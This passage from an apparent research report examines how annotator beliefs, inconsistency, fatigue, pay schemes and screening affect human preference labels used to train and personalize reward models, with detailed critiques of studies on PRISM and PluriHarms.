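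### Beliefs about what the model can do

Annotators' beliefs about the system they are judging can also affect their choices. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips, in which the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other, but always legally. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither.

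After removing people who failed attention checks and evening out the groups, the researchers had 46 participants in each. They analyzed only answers given with extremely high confidence. Participants who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is more likely to be the more cautious, by 31 percentage points over the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from participants who had watched no video.

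The participants who saw the crash presumably wanted the same things from a car as the others did, but had less confidence that this one could drive fast without hitting something. Annotators of language models might differ in a similar way. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a drug dosage may prefer the response that sends the user to a doctor, while someone who trusts the model may prefer the direct answer. The experiment didn't involve language models, so the size of this effect among annotators is a guess. But such a belief could last for months and leave a regular pattern in the labels under the annotator's ID.

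Annotators may also label differently when they know what the labels are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

### When a reading expresses a value

A person's reading of a criterion and the person's values arguably often go together, although this report has so far treated them as separate. Tom may read "helpful" as supportive because he believes that a grieving person needs comfort more than facts. Correcting his labels for this reading would then also remove that value from them.

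Ghafouri and colleagues themselves accept part of this, writing that criteria such as helpfulness contain trade-offs that annotators weigh according to their values. Razeghi goes further, drawing on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. On this view, everyone brings preconceptions from their own culture and language to a text, and a principle's demands become definite only when somebody applies it to a case. If so, there is no neutral reading of "helpful" to compare Tom's with.

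The best evidence for the reply comes from Röttger and colleagues. Annotators who were given a short definition disagreed about as much as those who gave their personal feelings, as one would expect if annotators use their own views to interpret a vague rule. This isn't conclusive, because each person answered only one version of the question, so nobody knows whether the same person would have given the same labels under both.

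The reply is weaker for annotators who had detailed rules or a lot of feedback. Agreement of 93.7% leaves little room for personal readings. In TL;DR, an annotator's unusual weighting of the criteria might come from the corrections they happened to receive.

An annotator's reading of the guidelines can also express a value without showing what the annotator would want for themselves. Ines may sincerely believe that a chatbot used by millions of strangers should stick to facts and leave comfort to friends, and label accordingly. If her own dog died, though, she would still want the sympathetic answer, and a model personalized on her labels would give her a list of symptoms instead.

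## Whether annotators repeat their own judgments

Ines would give the same labels if she judged the pairs again, even though those labels would mislead a model about what she wants. Many annotators may be less consistent. Having the same person judge the same item twice shows how consistent their judgments are, but consistent labels, like Ines's, don't necessarily reflect what the person prefers.

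A low score on this test is easier to interpret than a high one. If someone repeats their choices only half the time, their labels are no more consistent than random choices, and the retest formula implies that no model can predict them better than chance. A personalized model therefore can't learn any tastes they have from those labels.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that many preference labels are of this kind, and they draw partly on survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey dramatically changes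 the distribution of answers.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme case in 1995. People often have no ready-made preference, so they construct one while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people may choose one option over another but rate the second higher when they score the two separately. A constructed preference carries some information about what matters to a person, but it may differ on another day or in another format.

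Ghafouri and colleagues add two more categories, genuine preferences and measurement artifacts, which are failures of the rating process, such as an annotator misunderstanding the scale or not reading the response. They would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences, and fix the process that produces artifacts. They would give full weight in training only to genuine preferences.

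### Repeated responses in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues used text-similarity software to search PRISM and PluriHarms for cases in which one annotator had rated nearly the same thing twice. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%). They chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. In most datasets, a sizable minority of pairs will reach a threshold chosen that way, and in a normal distribution 32% would.

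Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 44 had exactly the same prompt, response and model. The scores in these pairs were 35 points apart on average. In one case, a participant wrote "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The participant gave that reply scores of 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers read each case and classified it by judgment, based partly on the kind of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

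| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Contested values | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for a piece of work | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All 44 cases | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

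In one case classed as a constructed preference, the user asked, "Do you think Kanye is a good role model?" The model declined to take a side, and the same annotator scored its answer 87 and 54 on separate occasions. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the researchers suggest that a different impression was stronger each time. In a case classed as an artifact, the model merely repeated the user's words, and one annotator scored the response both 47 and 1.

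The researchers acknowledge that these percentages don't show how many PRISM labels are non-attitudes, because they selected the cases for being inconsistent. The close link between content and category, which they present as evidence that the taxonomy is meaningful, follows partly from how they defined the categories. They counted a case as a non-attitude when the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, and a greeting hardly ever gives one.

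The 44 cases are also unusual in content, because a model seldom produces exactly the same text twice unless there is little to say. Greetings, thanks and similar exchanges make up 18 of them, whereas the main cluster of greetings accounts for only 1.6% of PRISM's opening prompts. A personalized model is very little worse if it can't learn how somebody likes to be greeted. Only four cases involve contested values, where Ghafouri and colleagues consider unstable preferences most worrying.

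### Identical responses on one screen

Ghafouri and colleagues say the repeated scores come from different occasions, but PRISM's design makes this doubtful for some of them. Kirk and colleagues explain that after the opening turn, participants saw two responses at a time from the same model, and that these could be identical. Several of the published examples clearly come from mid-conversation. In one, the participant thanked the model for its advice and gave two identical replies scores of 100 and 50.

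If those two replies appeared side by side, the scores aren't evidence that the participant changed their mind. PRISM recorded a score of 50 for any slider the participant didn't move, and Kirk and colleagues found a spike at that score. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a 50, so those participants may have rated one reply and not moved the slider for the other. A pair of identical replies does little harm to a reward model, because the model has to give both the same odds of being preferred, whichever one the participant scored higher.

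Kirk and colleagues had already checked how consistently people score identical responses, without selecting for disagreement. By coincidence, they also found 44 cases, nearly all with two copies of a response to the same opening prompt, usually from closely related models. The two scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8, and by no more than about 6 points in three quarters of the cases. This result is much more favorable, but it mostly reflects how precisely people use a slider, since they could easily see that the responses were the same.

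Repeats from separate conversations are also hard to interpret because participants scored each response next to others. A plain greeting may look fine beside a refusal but dull beside a livelier greeting, so a person with stable taste might score it differently each time. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report which responses appeared alongside the repeated ones. If a response and its repeat both came from opening turns, the responses beside them almost certainly came from different sets of models. PRISM drew four of its 21 models at random for each opening prompt, so when one model came up again, the chance of drawing the same other three was 1 in 1,140.

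### Different answers counted as inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, and they conclude that inconsistency is routine. That median is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. Both figures could be right if a few people contributed many consistent pairs, but more likely the figures come from different sets of pairs.

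The paper's appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, close to the median annotator's rate. The paper doesn't explain how the 683 pairs relate to this larger set. It gives a mean difference of 23.7 points, supposedly for the 683. But if only 20% of those pairs differed by 15 points or more, that 20% would have to differ by almost 60 points on average to produce that mean, whereas the 44 identical cases differed by 35. So the mean, like the median, probably comes from the larger set.

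The larger set is nearly the same size as the 42,306 comparisons between models that Kirk and colleagues count in PRISM. PRISM asked participants to score different answers to the same prompt, shown together, so most pairs in the larger set are probably two such answers that received different scores. Someone who scores one answer 80 and another 60 has expressed a preference between them without contradicting themselves. The smaller set has some of the same problem, since only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. The 56.4% figure is not evidence that annotators fail to repeat their judgments.

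### The same request in other words

The harm ratings in PluriHarms run from 0 to 100. The dataset has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at seven pairs of similar ones. They judged that three made the same request in different words. Annotators' two scores for these pairs were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

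| Request | Mean score, first wording | Mean score, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The Goldman Sachs pair probably looks consistent because nearly everyone considered both questions harmless, and scores near zero have little room to differ. On the reactor pair, the group as a whole scored the second wording about 15 points lower. Part of the inconsistency is therefore a reaction to the wording that many annotators shared, so it doesn't help distinguish one annotator ID from another. It is also debatable whether the two reactor prompts are equivalent. Only one researcher judged this, which the paper lists as a limitation.

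In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt worse, for instance because it asked for more graphic cruelty to an animal. Annotators scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases, which looks like carelessness or the lack of a settled view. In 27% of cases, or about 106, they scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. The appendix classifies these cases as consistent, but the first count must have included them among its 240 inconsistent pairs. The 16.7% for equivalent prompts is therefore a better measure of instability than the 36%.

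Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey of 15 people, using two pairs of equivalent harm prompts. About 13% of them, which would be two people, changed a score by 15 points or more.

### Strict annotators and steady ones

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Here the researchers used a different measure, the inconsistency ratio:

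inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's scores within one harm theme / variance expected in a random group of that person's scores

A theme is a subject such as self-harm or privacy. Annotators with lower ratios rated the prompts as more harmful overall (a correlation of −0.65), and the half with lower ratios gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency leans toward permissiveness rather than being neutral noise.

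However, the prompts within a theme are all different, so the ratio doesn't measure whether annotators repeat their own judgments. Suppose 100 of the 150 prompts belong to harmful themes and the other 50 are harmless. A strict annotator gives a score of 100 to every prompt in the harmful themes and 0 to the rest. A lenient annotator gives 100 only to the worse half of each harmful theme and 0 to everything else. Each annotator would give exactly the same scores as before if they did the task again.

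The strict annotator's scores don't vary within a harmful theme, so the ratio is 0. The lenient annotator's scores have a variance of 2,500 within a theme and about 2,200 in a random group, so the ratio is about 1.1, which is worse than random by this measure. The strict annotator's average score is 67 and the lenient annotator's is 33. Two perfectly steady people would reproduce the finding that "inconsistent" annotators are more permissive.

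Scores near the end of the scale have less room to vary, which contributes to this. Scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of m can't have a variance above m × (100 − m), which is 2,500 for a mean of 50 but only 900 for a mean of 90. Dividing by the variance of a person's other scores corrects for a general habit of bunching scores together, but not for bunching that occurs mainly within the harmful themes, as it does for the strict annotator.

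It is also unclear how the 18.6% was calculated. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above the midpoint. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the half with low ratios changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the half with high ratios changed it on 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may be the sum of two separate experiments. The researchers didn't compare these results with removing half the annotators at random, or simply the most lenient half, either of which could also change close verdicts. Because 13.2 points is the gap between the halves, dropping one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

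Annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted their ratios. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between annotators explain about 11% of the variance in the ratio, and differences between themes explain about half. We would expect this if the ratio mainly reflected how mixed the prompts within each theme are.

### Inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain why annotators contradict their own judgments. They say that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, and that inconsistency varies with the wording and the type of content. If annotators have stable preferences and are only inattentive, clearer tasks and better filtering would remove most of the inconsistency, and there would be no need to suppose that they lack opinions.

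The first reply would be strong, but the paper presents no analysis of annotators who passed such checks. The second is weaker than it looks, because attention probably also varies with content. People are more likely to skim a greeting than an answer about abortion. The scores of exactly 50 look a lot like inattention, and Ghafouri and colleagues blame confusion or careless reading for the high scores given to responses that only repeated the prompt.

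A label from an annotator who didn't read the response is as useless to a personalized reward model as one from an annotator with no preference, but researchers should respond to the two cases differently. An inattentive annotator may have firm preferences that a more careful session would reveal, whereas concentrating harder won't give a preference to someone who doesn't care how a chatbot greets them.

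### Self-agreement in other labeling tasks

Planned repeats are better evidence than accidental ones, and researchers have used them in other areas of language annotation. Maurer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran on how time and working in a second language affect whether people agree with their own earlier labels for hate speech.

For personalization, it is useful to compare how well people agree with themselves and how well they agree with others. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified techniques of social influence in texts and labeled some of the texts again at the end of the project. Their agreement with themselves averaged 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on the same scale as kappa, while agreement between different people was about 0.32 in both rounds. Each annotator thus had a somewhat lasting personal pattern, although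 much of their labeling changed. Experts agreed with themselves more (0.51) than non-experts did (0.39). Some of the changes may have been improvements, since the study examined whether annotators learn from the work.

Annotators can also agree more with each other than with their own earlier judgments. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored a selection of texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, which was higher than either person's correlation with their own first scores. The selection exaggerates the change because it deliberately included texts on which the annotators had first disagreed by more than 50 points, and unusually high or low scores tend to move back toward the middle on a second try. But scores also changed on texts where the annotators had first agreed within 3 points, mostly by up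 to 25 points.

Low self-agreement doesn't always mean that people lack an opinion. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts marked errors in machine-written descriptions of video clips and later marked 90 of the descriptions a second time. For the Italian descriptions, the kappa for self-agreement was 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing but only 0.19 for missing names. Whether a name is missing is hardly a matter of taste, so the experts presumably overlooked some omissions on one pass or the other through inattention. The figures are rough because each is based on a few dozen errors at most.

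Annotators can also be very consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of model responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, depending on the question. The study was about how similar models' responses are, which may be easier to judge consistently than which response is better. Across all four studies, self-agreement ranged from poor to very good depending on the task. None of them asked annotators which response they would want for themselves, and the consistency of the TL;DR annotators remains unknown.

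### How many annotators a reliable label needs

When single labels are unreliable, researchers usually average over several people. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured how many people are needed for a reliable average. They picked 100 exchanges from PRISM's unguided conversations and had new participants score two responses to each, either as text or as speech. About nine people scored each response in each format.

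They used the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves, and not from who scored them or from chance. For a single person reading text, it was 0.24. The reliability of an average over k people follows from the single-person figure ρ:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one annotator's labels have a reliability of ρ = 0.24, combining labels from three annotators raises it to about 0.49, from four to 0.56, and from nine to 0.74. Broukhim and colleagues rate reliability as poor with one annotator, moderate with three to four, and nearly good with nine. Reaching 0.9 would take about 29 annotators. Reliability was slightly higher for speech, at 0.31 for one annotator and 0.81 for about nine, but the difference could be due to chance.

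Even these averages don't guarantee a stable choice between responses. Readers' average ratings and listeners' average ratings favored the same response in only 53 of the 100 exchanges. One reason may be that the intraclass correlation also includes differences between exchanges. It can be high because some questions got better answers than others, even when the two answers to the same question are rated closely.

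Averaging over people doesn't help personalization, because it cancels out individual differences, including taste. The other 76% of the variation in a single text score combines taste, how people use the scale, and error, and the study can't separate these without repeated scores.

A personalized model can still average over many labels from one person. Suppose an annotator picks the shorter response 60% of the time, independently on each pair. If they judged the same pairs again, they would repeat only 52% of their choices, barely more than chance. But over 200 pairs, they would pick the shorter response about 120 times, while coin tosses would give 100, plus or minus about 7. A weak but lasting taste that affects many pairs can therefore be detectable even in someone who repeats individual judgments little more often than chance. However, Eldagla and colleagues found no usable personal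 pattern with about that much data per person.

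## Fatigue, attention, pay and screening

An annotator who picks the shorter response 60% of the time may like short responses, or may be tired and choose whatever takes less time to read. Tiredness and other working conditions can make labels more random, bias all annotators' labels in the same direction, or create a pattern in one annotator's labels. Only the last of these can be mistaken for individual taste, because random errors don't help predict an annotator's next label and a shared bias doesn't distinguish one annotator from another.

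### Order and tiredness

The label an annotator gives an item can depend on the previous item. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) found such effects in three datasets. After giving one label, annotators could be more or less likely to give it again, and a poor item could raise or lower the score of the next one.

If every annotator sees the items in the same order, they all give a shifted score to the item after a very poor one. If each annotator sees a different random order, two people's scores for the same item may differ partly because of what each had just read. These effects mostly average out over thousands of labels, but a PRISM participant gave only about 46 scores.

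Tiredness builds up gradually. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students' agreement with one another fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. They also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds, but they worked no faster on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

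The researchers also looked for "autopilot", in which an annotator gives one label again and again without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, and the growth was clear for only two of the three students. This looks like fatigue tied to particular IDs. But runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. For labels in random order,

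average run length = 1 / (1 − the sum of the squared shares of each label).

The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels even if no one repeats labels out of inattention. A student who called 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85. The two students' longer runs could therefore come from a change in what they counted as neutral.

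Timing predicted agreement best. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of each other, 0.80 for gaps of up to a day and 0.65 for longer gaps. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. That hardly explains why agreement was so much lower when the gap was a few minutes. Three people who reached the same tweet within a minute 901 times may well have been sitting together and talking, although the software hid their labels from each other. The later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines, so the study can't isolate the effect of tiredness.

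In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labeled examples of antithesis, a figure of speech, in research papers. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the work. The other's rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labeled on different days, but was flat within each batch. Tiredness would more likely cause a drift within a batch, so this annotator probably came back with a different mood or standard.

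This matters most for people who gave all their labels in one sitting, as many PRISM participants probably did. Any effect tied to their ID then mixes their lasting preferences with their state that day. Splitting their labels at random into training and test sets doesn't separate the two, because both sets come from the same day. When someone compares two responses, a harsher mood would mostly cancel out because it affects both, but impatience with long responses would still favor the shorter one.

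*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of this variation comes from items, annotators and occasions. Four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and returned to the task two months later. In a typical case, a label differed from the consensus about 18% of the time. The rate rises to about 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more prone to deviate, and 22% for an occasion one standard deviation worse. The last two figures are rough because they come from four people and two rounds, but they suggest that temporary conditions can matter nearly as much as lasting differences between people, at least in a task with few differences of taste.

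### Distressing work

Some annotators spend their days reading about abuse, violence or suicide. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained strain from such work changes which responses people prefer. The paper calls this change in the person a rater state shift, and calls it a rater state confound when it affects the recorded label.

They show with algebra that such a shift would survive averaging. Let p₀ be the probability that annotators choose response A without strain, f the fraction of labels they give under strain, and δ the change that strain causes. Then

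recorded share choosing A = p₀ + f × δ.

If p₀ is 50%, a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, and strain adds 15 percentage points, the recorded share is 53%. Collecting more labels makes this figure more precise but doesn't bring it back to 50%. A reward model fitted to it would score A about 0.12 higher than B. Training the language model on those rewards can enlarge the effect, because it multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

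If all annotators were equally strained, the shift would be the same under every ID, but a company may send most of the distressing prompts to a few people. With the same δ, an annotator who gives 80% of their labels under strain would choose A 62% of the time, while one who gives no labels under strain would choose it 50% of the time. A personalized reward model would learn this as a difference in taste.

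Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of f and δ as illustrations and have no data from raters. The rest of their framework is a proposal. They predict that strained raters favor responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice, and that this preference grows with exposure. Testing the prediction about exposure would require companies' internal records. Their planned pilot would instead measure validation in the answers of three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, to 200 prompts. The pilot can't test the effect of strain on people, since GPT-4o rated the new response pairs used in Tulu 3's preference training. They describe it as a check of their measuring instrument.

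The public evidence of strain on workers comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarize reporters' accounts of repeated exposure to violent material, high volumes of work, insecure contracts and little psychological support. Some of the same vendors supply preference annotators, but public sources rarely show whether the same people do both jobs.

Some evidence suggests that an annotator's state of mind affects ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 annotators went through an exercise meant to bring out their lived experience, and 44 did not. The first group gave higher harm ratings on average (3.12 against 2.78, p = 0.029). The difference was no smaller among people without relevant experience, so the exercise mostly raised ratings across the group. It was also brief, so its effect may not resemble that of months of distressing work.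 Ratings of the same item varied more in the first group too, but that may be partly because it had about 20 ratings per item and the other group about 15.

### Attention

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe inattention with one number, η (eta). An annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful annotator would pick A with probability p, then

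recorded probability of A = η × p + (1 − η) × 0.5.

Suppose an annotator judges 70% of comparisons carefully (η = 0.7) and picks at random on the rest. If they would pick A 90% of the time when careful, they pick it 78% of the time overall (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). Similarly, a 60% preference becomes 57%, and a 100% preference becomes 85%. The reward difference implied by the 90% preference shrinks from 2.20 to 1.27.

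This kind of inattention makes a person's tastes look weaker but doesn't reverse them, and the reduction is proportionally larger for strong tastes than for weak ones. Small personal weights under an ID can therefore come from either indifference or careless reading.

Annotators do seem to differ in how often they later reject their own labels. In a second analysis, Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error if the same annotator later rejected it together with its explanation. The typical error rate was about 7%, but it would be 21% for an annotator whose tendency to err was one standard deviation above average and 2% for one whose tendency was one standard deviation below. Which item was being labeled made almost no difference to the error rate.

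Annotators who want to save effort can also follow a simple rule instead of answering at random. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) had 73 Mechanical Turk workers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short passages. They measured six signs of shortcuts, including spending little time, copying text from the passage and habitually listing the correct answer first. Fourteen percent of the workers were in the top quarter on at least four signs. Only about 4% would be if the signs were unrelated, so shortcuts tend to cluster in the same people, although some of the signs may overlap. The signs also correlated moderately with scores on tests of whether people question their first intuition.

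Malaviya and colleagues found almost no link between workers' use of shortcuts and how many questions they had already written. This suggests lasting habits more than fatigue, but the study asked workers to write at most 32 questions, so they had little time to get tired. An annotator comparing responses could have a similar habit, such as always choosing the longer one or the one with headings, and a personalized reward model can learn that rule.

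### Checks and bonuses

Companies can't observe η directly. One way to estimate it is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the annotator agrees. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell careful work from somewhat careless work, even under ideal conditions. Most pairs in those datasets are close calls, and careful people often disagree on them.

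Expert checks also penalize unusual tastes. If an expert picks A 90% of the time on certain pairs and a careful annotator picks A only 10% of the time, they would agree on 18% of those pairs. If the annotator stopped reading and flipped a coin, agreement with the expert would rise to 50%.

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend giving annotators some pairs twice and checking whether they repeat their answer, which doesn't depend on anyone else's taste. In their model,

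retest agreement = 0.5 + η × (1 − δ) / 2,

where δ now measures how often a careful annotator would answer differently on a second reading. Someone who picks A 90% of the time when careful would repeat 82% of their answers, which makes δ 0.36. With η = 0.7, the formula gives 72%.

The formula assumes that anyone who was careful the first time is also careful the second time. If attention varies independently between the two occasions, the annotator's recorded preference is 78% both times, but they repeat only 66% of their answers. A company that put 66% into the formula would estimate η at 0.49 instead of 0.7. If the company knows that attention varies this way, it can easily correct the error by replacing η with η² in the formula.

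A harder problem is that annotators can pass the consistency check perfectly by following a fixed rule. Someone who always picks the longer response will give the same answer whenever a comparison is repeated, without reading either response, and will appear to be the most careful annotator in the project. A bonus for consistency could therefore encourage annotators to replace random errors, which a personalized model would average out, with a rule that the model would learn as their preference.

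A company can pay the bonus as a fixed amount to everyone whose consistency exceeds a threshold, or in proportion to consistency. Liu and colleagues compare each scheme to an ideal in which the company sees η directly. If the company checks four times as many labels, the shortfall from this ideal shrinks to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to slightly less than half under a threshold. A threshold gives annotators a reason to work harder only while the extra effort might change whether they pass. The researchers prove these results mathematically, assuming that annotators weigh pay against effort in a particular way, but do not test the contracts on people.

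### Hourly pay, piece rates and matching

A piece rate rewards speed. At 30 cents per comparison, an annotator who takes two minutes earns $9 an hour, and one who takes 40 seconds earns $27. Annotators can answer without judging the responses by flipping a coin or following a fixed rule. Both are equally fast, but a rule is less likely to be caught if the company repeats some items to check consistency. Hourly pay, which OpenAI used for TL;DR, removes the direct gain from rushing, but annotators may still speed up. Abdulmumin and colleagues' students were paid by the hour and still more than halved their time per tweet, though some of that was probably due to practice.

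Some schemes pay annotators for matching each other because nobody has a correct answer to check their labels against. Suppose an annotator gets 10 cents for matching a randomly selected colleague's choice. The annotator prefers the short response but believes that 70% of colleagues will pick the long one. They can expect to earn 3 cents on average by honestly picking the short response and 7 by picking the long one. The annotator's own preference affects which answer pays more only if it changes their estimate of what colleagues will pick.

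Annotators who share the majority's taste lose nothing by answering honestly under this scheme, so it suppresses the minority tastes that personalization is meant to serve. Labels may still differ between annotator IDs, because annotators make different guesses about what others like. A personalized reward model would then learn each person's idea of the typical annotator. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance stops annotators from profiting by always giving the same popular answer, but they can still profit by guessing the majority's choice on each pair.

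### Annotators who use a chatbot

Paying by output also gives workers a reason to hand the work to a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarize research abstracts for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They used keystroke data and a classifier that detects machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

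The figure doesn't apply directly to preference labels. Choosing a response takes one click, so a chatbot would save an annotator only the reading, and the researchers say it is unclear how far the result applies to tasks less suited to language models. The estimate is also three years old, and chatbots have since become better and more common.

If an annotator lets a chatbot choose the labels, the dataset records the chatbot's preferences under the annotator's ID. These preferences may be more regular than a person's, so the labels could pass a consistency check and be easy to predict. If several annotators use the same chatbot, they will look like people with similar tastes, which is the pattern that methods for clustering annotators are designed to find.

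### Screening

Companies also influence the preferences in a dataset by choosing which annotators to hire and keep. OpenAI kept TL;DR annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers, and a simple calculation shows how strongly such a test can affect who stays.

Suppose that everyone, including the researchers, errs on 16% of pairs. Most applicants share the researchers' tastes and agree with them on 73% of pairs. One applicant in five has an unusual taste that reverses the right answer on 20% of pairs, which lowers agreement to 64%. The company gives each applicant 100 comparisons and accepts those who agree with the researchers on at least 70. About 79% of the ordinary applicants pass, but only 12% of the unusual ones do. Screening therefore reduces the unusual group's share from 20% of applicants to 4% of annotators before labeling begins.

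An applicant with ordinary tastes who makes mistakes on 30% of pairs would also agree 64% of the time. The company can't distinguish careless applicants from those with unusual tastes by their scores, and it rejects most applicants of both kinds. Applicants with unusual tastes can also pass by learning to give the answers the researchers want. The dataset then includes their IDs, but their labels don't reflect their unusual tastes.

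OpenAI used similar screening for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues chose about 40 contractors, partly for agreeing with the researchers on which responses were better and which texts were sensitive. They also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them. Its members agreed with each other about 77% of the time, compared with about 73% for the screened group.

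The screened group's lower agreement suggests that screening did not remove many unusual tastes. Perhaps there were few to remove, because people who sign up with the same vendors already resemble each other. The groups may also have differed in how carefully they worked. The reward models predicted the choices of screened annotators about 72% of the time when they had trained on those annotators' labels, and about 70% of the time when they had not. Such a small drop suggests that these 40 people wanted broadly similar things, or had learned to choose as if they did.

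## Judging a stranger's request and judging one's own

Even a careful, well-paid annotator usually judges answers to somebody else's question. One ChatGPT user asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. The user presumably meant the three Spider-Man films they planned to watch, and knew how busy their week was. An annotator would have to guess what "them" meant before deciding which answer was better.

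People who ask a question know what they meant, usually need the answer, and face the consequences if it is wrong, whether or not anyone pays them to judge it. Paid annotators can judge answers to their own questions, and volunteers can judge answers to other people's, as the 28 volunteers in Shenfeld and colleagues' test did.

An annotator's guesses about what strangers want can also look like the annotator's own taste. An annotator who likes long answers will still keep choosing short ones if they assume that other people want a quick overview.

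### Paid judges and their own searches

In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) kept the judges and their pay the same and changed only whose query was judged. They asked paid search assessors in the United States to pick queries from their own Google history that they had typed for personal reasons, and collected 23,530 queries. In each experiment, assessors compared two lists of results for their own queries and for five queries from other people. The screen didn't show whose query it was, and the instructions were to pick the list they would prefer if they had made the search.

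In five experiments, the researchers made one of the two lists worse on average, for example by showing Google's 42nd to 50th results below the top result instead of its 12th to 20th. Choosing the better list scored 1, having no preference 0, and choosing the worse list −1. The owners of the queries scored higher on average in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

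The differences between owners' and non-owners' average scores were small, from 0.003 to 0.049. The largest is equivalent to about five choices in 100 moving from "no preference" to the better list. Small differences can still greatly reduce the number of judgments needed to detect an effect, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the average score. If non-owners average 0.10 and owners average 0.14, detecting the effect takes about half as many judgments from owners. In the experiments, the reduction ranged from zero to 44%.

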